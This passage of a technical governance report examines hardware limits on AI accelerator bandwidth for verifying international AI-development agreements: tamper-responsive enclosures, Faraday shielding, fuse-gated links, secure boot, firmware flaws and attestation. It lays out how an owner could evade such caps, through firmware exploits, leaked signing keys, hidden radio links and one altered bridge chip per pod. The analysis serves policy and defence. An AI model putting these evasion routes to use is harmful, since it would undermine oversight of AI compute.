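A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and inspectors can use the kinds of seals and cameras that monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would be difficult. This is less reassuring for a pod cap, because an attacker needs to open only one enclosure in each pod. Inspectors would therefore have to check every pod's seals instead of a small sample.

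Tamper evidence also depends on the owner fearing the consequences. A government that has openly left an agreement no longer cares whether inspectors find a broken seal. Limits in networking equipment have the same weakness. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that a country could easily undo them after a change in domestic priorities, and compare this to the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement. They think an easy way out may make countries more willing to sign, but conclude that a limit meant to last for decades has to be more permanent.

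A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to tampering without inspectors. In one design, a fine mesh of conductors runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the server is unplugged.

Erasing secret keys is a sufficient response if the aim is to stop data theft. For a bandwidth cap, the accelerator must also stop working, because otherwise the owner could simply use it without the limiter. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy it:

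- Capacitors, charged during normal operation, can send an excessive voltage through critical parts. This needs no change to the main chip, so it suits existing accelerators.
- Thousands or millions of one-time fuses spread through the chip can make it unusable. The maker has to include them in the original design.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. This option is more experimental.

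Another option is to derive a secret key from the exact electrical properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, so the accelerator can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. This works without a battery, but one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every accelerator of that type.

A serious drawback is that a false alarm could destroy every accelerator in the enclosure. An enemy who could trigger the response remotely would also have a powerful weapon, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism separate from the programmable parts.

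The best evidence that such enclosures can work comes from cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices made by IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. But Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate how much it would cost to defeat each additional device. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against physical attacks by states as an open problem.

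### What FlexHEG would add

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is the 2024 proposal for a secure processor that inspects everything going in and out of an accelerator. The processor, now called a guarantee processor, shares a tamper-responsive enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. Petrie and colleagues would also let several accelerators share one enclosure and one processor.

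In the version Petrie and Aarne call an "interlock", all the accelerator's traffic passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer it controls. The owner could not bypass a limiter placed there without opening the enclosure.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processors could also use encryption to control which accelerators work together. Before a job starts, each processor can request permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of devices, and that permission can include limits on bandwidth and time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all PCIe traffic about 0.5%.

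For existing servers, they suggest using a modified network adapter as the interlock. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the adapter, so to enforce a bandwidth cap, the enclosure has to surround every accelerator on the same NVLink network.

Owners who want to keep their models and data private might accept a cap to avoid closer inspection. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an owner who proves that a cluster is small and has limited bandwidth to the outside might not have to report in detail what runs on it.

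FlexHEG's rules can be updated, so they are not a permanent limit, but the same enclosure could protect a simpler circuit with a fixed limit. That circuit would need no updates, so nobody would have to guard the keys used to approve them, and auditors would have much less to examine.

The work is at an early stage. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues mention a prototype made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 per unit, but it was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

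### How much to enclose

An enclosure can surround a single chip, a server tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around one type of accelerator. But they also say that one successful attack on a larger enclosure exposes more accelerators.

For a pod cap, that disadvantage matters less, because one freed chip can send the gradients of its whole pod. Suppose one attempt in ten to open an enclosure succeeds, and every failure destroys the contents. With one enclosure per chip, an attacker loses nine chips on average before freeing one, or 7% of a 128-chip pod. With one enclosure around the whole pod, the attacker loses nine pods on average before freeing one. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a pod-sized enclosure makes failure far more expensive whenever the success rate is well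 below 100%.

A single enclosure around the pod also hides the cables between its chips. Separate enclosures would leave those cables exposed, so the chips would have to encrypt all traffic between them.

### Hidden radio links

A pod can have perfect limits on all its cables and still leak data by radio. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden device sending about 500 Mb/s, similar to a 5G phone, could let a pod take part in distributed training. That rate is 500 times their suggested cap, and enough to send a 2 GB update like Covenant's in 32 seconds. Even Bluetooth, at 2 Mb/s, would be twice as fast as the cap.

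They therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a closed metal shell that blocks radio signals. A real cage weakens the signals without stopping them entirely. How much is enough follows from the formula for the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With a band of 100 MHz and a signal 31 times as strong as the noise, C is 500 Mb/s. If the cage weakens the signal 10,000-fold, C falls to about 450 kb/s, which is still nearly half the cap. A 100-million-fold reduction, which good shielded rooms can achieve, lowers C to about 45 b/s.

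The owner can recover some of the lost signal with a stronger transmitter or a receiver next to the cage, so the shielding needs a wide margin. Power cables can also carry data, as they do in home networking kits, so they need filters where they enter the cage. The permitted data connection is safer as a metal-free optical fibre, because metal wires can carry radio signals through the cage wall.

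### Heat and broken parts

A sealed enclosure must let out a lot of heat. An NVIDIA B200 can produce 1,200 watts, so 72 of them can produce about 86 kilowatts. Air cooling needs openings, and an attacker could put tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. Liquid cooling is easier to combine with a seal. The coolant can circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant crosses the boundary.

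Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2% cost increase under normal conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from the top.

Repairs may be harder to fit into that budget than cooling. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure once it is closed. But assuming each accelerator has a 2% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 has more than a 75% chance of at least one failure in that time. Over four years it would lose five or six accelerators on average, not counting failures of switches, pumps and power supplies.

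The maker could include spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. Adding six spares to a 72-chip rack would increase the number of accelerators by about 8%. Spares work best in racks like the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches. In Google's TPU clusters, accelerators connect to their neighbours in a grid, so one failed chip interrupts routes that other chips use.

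When the spares run out, the operator has to accept a smaller pod or have the enclosure opened. Opening a tamper-responsive enclosure requires an authorised way to switch off its sensors, which an attacker could also try to use. Inspectors would have to watch the repair and check for hidden transmitters before sealing the pod again.

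## How easily could firmware undo each kind of limit?

New firmware can lift any limit that firmware applies, even one recorded in a fuse. It can't lift a limit that a fuse imposes directly on the circuit or replace a missing wire. A sealed enclosure doesn't prevent anyone from installing new firmware, because firmware arrives over the server's ordinary data connections.

### Who can lift what

The table covers software only and leaves out physical work on the chip or board.

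| What holds the limit | The owner | Someone with a firmware flaw | The maker, with its signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register that signed firmware sets | Sometimes | Probably | Yes |
| Fuse that firmware reads and applies | Rarely | Probably | Yes |
| Fuse that gates the circuit directly | No | Only through an open override | Only through an open override |
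| Missing circuit or wire | No | No | No |

A driver setting barely counts as a limit, because the owner's administrator can change it with one command. The monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built is weaker still, because it only reports traffic and runs on the operator's own machines. They call it "trivially spoofable" and expect an average developer could hide a violation with little effort. The monitor also reads its counters only every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts between readings until a separate alarm, set at 2 GB per hour, went off.

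Outsiders can interfere with monitoring software too. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA program that reads temperature, workload and errors from a server's accelerators and publishes them for monitoring systems. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that let strangers crash the program over the network, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Researchers found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the program to the internet without a password, and about a quarter of those were vulnerable to the flaw. An inspector relying on these readings would see a gap in the data and could not easily tell whether an outsider had caused it or the server's operator had interrupted the readings deliberately.

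A register set by signed firmware is harder to change, and how much harder depends on the register's value at power-on. If the links start at full speed and firmware has to slow them, any fault that makes the firmware skip that step leaves the chip uncapped. The cap survives such a fault if the links start slow and firmware has to speed them up. The maker can also add a lock bit, which blocks further writes to the register until the next restart. An attacker then needs a flaw in one of the few programs that run before the bit is set.

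The owner may not need a flaw to remove the cap if the maker also sells an uncapped version of the chip. The firmware for that version carries a genuine signature, so the capped chip might accept it. Owners of the Radeon HD 6950 did much the same when they installed firmware from a faster card. A fuse that records the limit prevents this, as long as every official firmware version checks the fuse and applies the limit. The fuse adds almost no protection against a flaw or a new release from the maker, because firmware installed either way can ignore it.

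If a fuse gates the circuit directly, firmware has nothing to change. The remaining software risks are a test override that the maker forgot to close, and an encoding that lets someone re-enable the lane by writing more fuses. The second risk is realistic because some fuses stay writable after the sale. For certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA describes a diagnostic procedure that programs fuses to permanently deactivate faulty memory channels. The two-fuse encoding guards against re-enabling the lane this way, as long as the maker has already written the first fuse of the pair.

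The repair could also be useful to regulators, because if accelerators have similar fuses for their links, the maker could permanently disable links on chips it has already sold. But NVIDIA's notice covers only memory channels, and the owner would have to let someone run the procedure.

### How secure boot works

Secure boot is the process that keeps unsigned firmware off a chip. The maker signs each firmware image with a private key and builds the matching public key into the chip. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone who has the private key can produce one. A typical chip starts in five steps:

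1. A small security processor runs boot code from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture.
2. The boot code loads the first piece of firmware, calculates its hash and checks the maker's signature on that hash. If someone has changed even one bit, the hash comes out differently, the check fails and the chip stops.
3. The boot code compares the firmware's version number with a counter stored in fuses, and stops if the number is too low.
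4. The chip starts this first piece of firmware, which then checks the next piece in the same way.
5. The last pieces set up the links and write the registers, including any that hold a bandwidth cap.

A flaw early in this chain undermines every later step, because compromised code can skip the checks that should follow.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed part of the chain for NVIDIA's H100. The firmware is secret, so they observed the driver's communication with the chip and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. A security processor on the chip starts first, and the driver then sends it two firmware images from the host. The security processor starts the system processor only after checking NVIDIA's signatures on both images. The system processor initialises the GPU and manages its resources, so it is a plausible place for firmware to apply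 a limit on the links.

Because the firmware images come from the host, the owner can choose which signed version the chip receives. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the version counter is meant to stop the owner from going back to it. When the maker fixes a serious flaw, it gives the new firmware a higher number. Once that firmware is installed, the chip burns another fuse and then rejects anything older. With 32 fuses, the maker can retire old firmware 32 times.

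O'Gara and colleagues describe the same rule for a licensing scheme in which a chip works only with a licence from a regulator. Each new licence has a higher number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used.

A counter can't stop an owner from keeping a flawed firmware version, because the fuse burns only when the next version is installed. The security module that CNAS outlined would block a chip without up-to-date firmware, but the chip needs outside information to determine which version is current. An expiring licence is one way to provide that information, but someone would have to keep issuing licences for as long as the cap lasts, while a fuse that gates the circuit directly needs no further attention.

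### Flaws in signed firmware

A signature proves who released the firmware, but the signed code can still contain mistakes. NVIDIA's disclosures from 2025 and 2026 cover nearly every component that could implement a cap in firmware.

NVIDIA issued a bulletin on 30 September 2026 that lists 98 flaws in its GPU driver package, some of them in firmware. The company rates 63 of the 98 as high severity, according to the Japanese news site Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Possible consequences include running an attacker's code and gaining extra privileges.

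For NVLink switches, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records a misconfiguration in the LS10 chip that could let an attacker set "an unsafe debug access level". Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* identifies LS10 as an NVSwitch. The flaw affects both Hopper and Blackwell systems. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23301* describes the same problem in the VBIOS, the accelerator's start-up firmware. Engineers use debug access to reach settings that ordinary software can't, so a cap has to block it. But NVIDIA names only denial of service, meaning a crash or an outage, as the possible result, and scores the switch flaw 4.2 out of 10. These two records are therefore weak evidence that anyone could have changed a link's speed.

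The switch trays in NVIDIA's racks run NVOS, and Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports a high-severity flaw in NVOS's remote login settings. An owner gains little from this flaw today because they already administer the tray. If NVIDIA locked the tray to enforce a cap, the owner could use flaws of this kind to regain access.

For network adapters, the most serious recent case is in the BlueField-3, the DPU that Amodo tested. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that a flaw in the part that presents a virtual network adapter to the host could let an attacker write data to arbitrary places in memory and run code. NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0. *TZCERT-SU-26-3665 (NVIDIA Security Update)* (2026), a notice from Tanzania's computer emergency response team (TZ-CERT), warns that the July flaws in NVIDIA's networking products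 and monitoring software may let an attacker take control of a system. Flaws at the boundary between the host and the DPU matter because a limiter on the DPU's own cores is useful only if the host can't control those cores.

Board controllers have a poor security record too. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that on servers with eight-chip Hopper boards, an administrator of the baseboard management controller could take over the separate controller that manages the accelerator board. NVIDIA fixed this in firmware version 1.6.0, but Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes the same kind of takeover on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 flaws in baseboard controller firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits.

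Severity scores are a poor guide to how much these flaws threaten a bandwidth cap, because scoring treats the attacker as someone other than the owner. The flaw in Mondoo's record scores 6.7, partly because the attacker first needs administrator access, which an owner already has. A flaw that lets outsiders in over the internet scores higher but may give the owner no new access. The usual remedy, an update, also depends on the owner, who may prefer to keep the flaw.

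A flaw reported in November 2025 fits this situation better. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, it lets privileged users access protected areas of the chip in the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer. Data-centre accelerators are different chips, so the flaw does not directly apply to them.

These notices show that people regularly find flaws in the kind of code that would have to enforce a cap, although none describes a way to raise a link's bandwidth. The cap would have to last ten years or more, and owners would have strong reasons to look for such flaws.

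The read-only boot code is the worst place for a mistake, because an update can't replace that code. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot code of an NVIDIA chip used in Nintendo's Switch console, and no update could repair the consoles already sold.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making the protected part as small as possible and proving mathematically that its most critical software behaves as intended. They also suggest varying the designs so that one flaw unlocks only a fraction of chips. Regular replacement would also help, since each generation can correct the last one's mistakes. They assume that accelerators last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two. Replacement helps less if an owner keeps old chips running because they can be unlocked.

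### Leaked keys and ordered signatures

Firmware signed with a stolen key passes the chip's signature check. In 2023, hackers published firmware-signing keys they had stolen from the computer maker MSI.

A chip can carry several public keys, with fuses that can cancel one if the matching private key leaks. But the cancellation arrives in an update, which the owner can decline to install. The version counter doesn't help either, because anyone with the leaked key can give forged firmware any version number.

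The maker can also deliberately sign an unlocked version of the firmware. O'Gara and colleagues mention that Intel already sells licences, through Intel On Demand, that unlock functions already present in a chip. A government could order a maker in its territory to unlock a bandwidth cap in a similar way. Under an agreement between the United States and China, for example, Chinese officials would have to trust that NVIDIA never signs an unlocked version for American data centres.

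The maker can reduce the damage from a stolen unlocking file by tying each file to one chip's serial number, as O'Gara and colleagues propose for licences. The owner then can't use the file on other chips, but someone who holds the signing key can still produce a file for each chip.

Requiring more than one signature gives better protection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any change to a governance mechanism unless several countries have approved it. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's key has a 1% chance per year of leaking. Over ten years, a single key has a 9.6% chance of leaking. If the chip requires two signatures and the leaks are independent, the chance that both keys leak is about 0.9%. A government that can order its own maker to sign would also still need the other country's approval. Requiring two signatures does not protect against a flaw in code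 that both countries have signed.

### Two limits on consumer cards

Software has already removed limits that NVIDIA placed on its gaming cards. In March 2021 NVIDIA mistakenly published a test driver that removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its GeForce RTX 3060 card in some configurations. In 2024 the start-up tiny corp released a modified NVIDIA driver that let GeForce RTX 4090 cards exchange data directly, which NVIDIA's own driver did not allow.

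The second case is closer to a bandwidth cap because it concerns data moving between accelerators. In both cases, the hardware already had the capability and software restricted it. A limit in a data-centre chip's driver would be just as vulnerable to removal, and probably more so, since the chip's owner may be a state with a large budget.

The mining case also shows that a maker can undo its own limit by accident. If a limit is in firmware, every release has to preserve it for as long as the maker supports the chip. One mistaken release with a valid signature is enough to remove the limit, because owners will keep copies of that release.

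We can't learn much about stronger limits from either case. NVIDIA wanted to separate its gaming customers from its business customers and from miners, and it could tolerate some users getting around the limits. A maker that had to satisfy a treaty could spend more on protection. Neither case tested a fuse that gates a link directly.

### One success, many devices

The cost of freeing a group of chips is roughly

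total cost = D + n × c

where D is the cost of finding a method, n is the number of devices to alter and c is the cost of altering each one. For work in a laboratory, c is high. For a firmware flaw it is close to zero, because data centres already have tools that install firmware on thousands of servers. NVIDIA points out that a compromised board controller can give an attacker hidden access to a whole fleet.

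The 10,000 servers in the earlier example contain 80,000 chips. If finding a method costs $20 million and laboratory work costs $10,000 per chip (both invented figures), the laboratory route costs $820 million for all the chips, while exploiting a firmware flaw costs little more than the initial $20 million. The firmware attack can also finish in days, and the owner can repeat it on every new server of the same model.

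Under a pod cap, the owner needs to alter only one chip per pod, not every chip as that comparison assumes. The altered chip can act as the bridge that O'Gara and colleagues describe and carry the averaged gradients for the rest. In a pod of 128 chips, the other 127 stay within the cap and would pass any test of their links. The owner in the example then needs only 625 altered chips, so the laboratory route costs $20 million plus $6.25 million. Bridging therefore removes most of the advantage that physical limits have over firmware.

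A server's management controller could also serve as the bridge between pods. With compression like Covenant's, each pod sends about 2 GB every 20 minutes. A 1 Gb/s management port could send that in 16 seconds and receive the updates of 19 other pods in about five minutes. If the host's connection to the controller is fast enough, a flaw in the controller could undo a cap that the accelerator enforces perfectly.

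If every pod has one altered chip, inspectors who test 128 chips chosen at random from all the pods have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they instead test all 128 chips in a single pod, they are certain to find one, provided the test can recognise it and they also check the pod's adapters and controllers.

### Attestation as a check on firmware

Testing every chip by hand is slow, so most proposals rely on remote attestation, in which the chip sends signed reports about itself. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the process for Hopper GPUs. The checker generates a random number and requests a report that includes it, so that an old report can't be reused. The GPU signs its measurements, which are hashes of firmware and settings. The checker then confirms that the GPU's certificate is genuine,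 verifies the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

The identity key behind the signature is stored in a fuse on the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a different key into each H100 during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it.

Attestation now covers networking hardware as well as accelerators. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists recent ConnectX adapters, the BlueField-3 and the newest NVLink switch chip. For a rack's switch tray, NVIDIA documents separate reports on the switch firmware, the board controller and the start-up software. The signatures use 384-bit elliptic curves, so forging a signature would take an ordinary computer about 2^192 operations.

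The measurements can also reveal changes to fuses. After the memory repair on Hopper GPUs, the chips' measurements no longer matched the expected values, and attestation failed until NVIDIA released a driver that recognised the repair. A changed link fuse could show up in the same way if the maker includes it in the measurements. But a legitimate repair can also look like tampering, and NVIDIA had to publish a notice about this one that customers could show to their security teams.

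An attestation report identifies the firmware a chip loaded. If that firmware has a flaw and the owner exploits it after start-up, the measurements in the report may not change. A regulator can refuse versions with known flaws, which pressures owners to update, but won't know to refuse a version whose flaw only the owner has found.

Another gap is that NVIDIA's list for the switch tray has no entry for the forwarding tables, which an administrator can rewrite while the switch is running. The list does include firmware images, boot loaders and boot settings. The forum user had read the source code of NVIDIA's checking tool and still had to ask what one of the measurements covered. An inspector would need documentation of what that measurement covers, and to verify a cap, the measurements would have to include the limit itself.

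Attestation also depends on the maker. NVIDIA issues the certificates and supplies the reference values, and Confident Security's tool sends its evidence to a verification service that NVIDIA runs. If NVIDIA signed unlocked firmware under orders, it could also add that firmware to the approved list. A regulator could keep its own list and accept only firmware that its experts have examined, but NVIDIA would have to show them the source code.

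Attestation covers only the devices that someone queries. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that any attestation of their monitor must show that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its figures. Signed reports help show that the figures are unaltered, but they can't reveal an undeclared adapter, so someone still has to look inside the server.

Finally, the owner could try to extract a chip's identity key and use it to sign false reports about the chip's firmware. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's protections are not designed to withstand an attacker who opens the package. Such an attack could easily destroy the chip, however. Each chip has a different key, so the owner would have to repeat the work for every chip whose reports they want to falsify. With a bridge, they would have to do this for one chip per pod.
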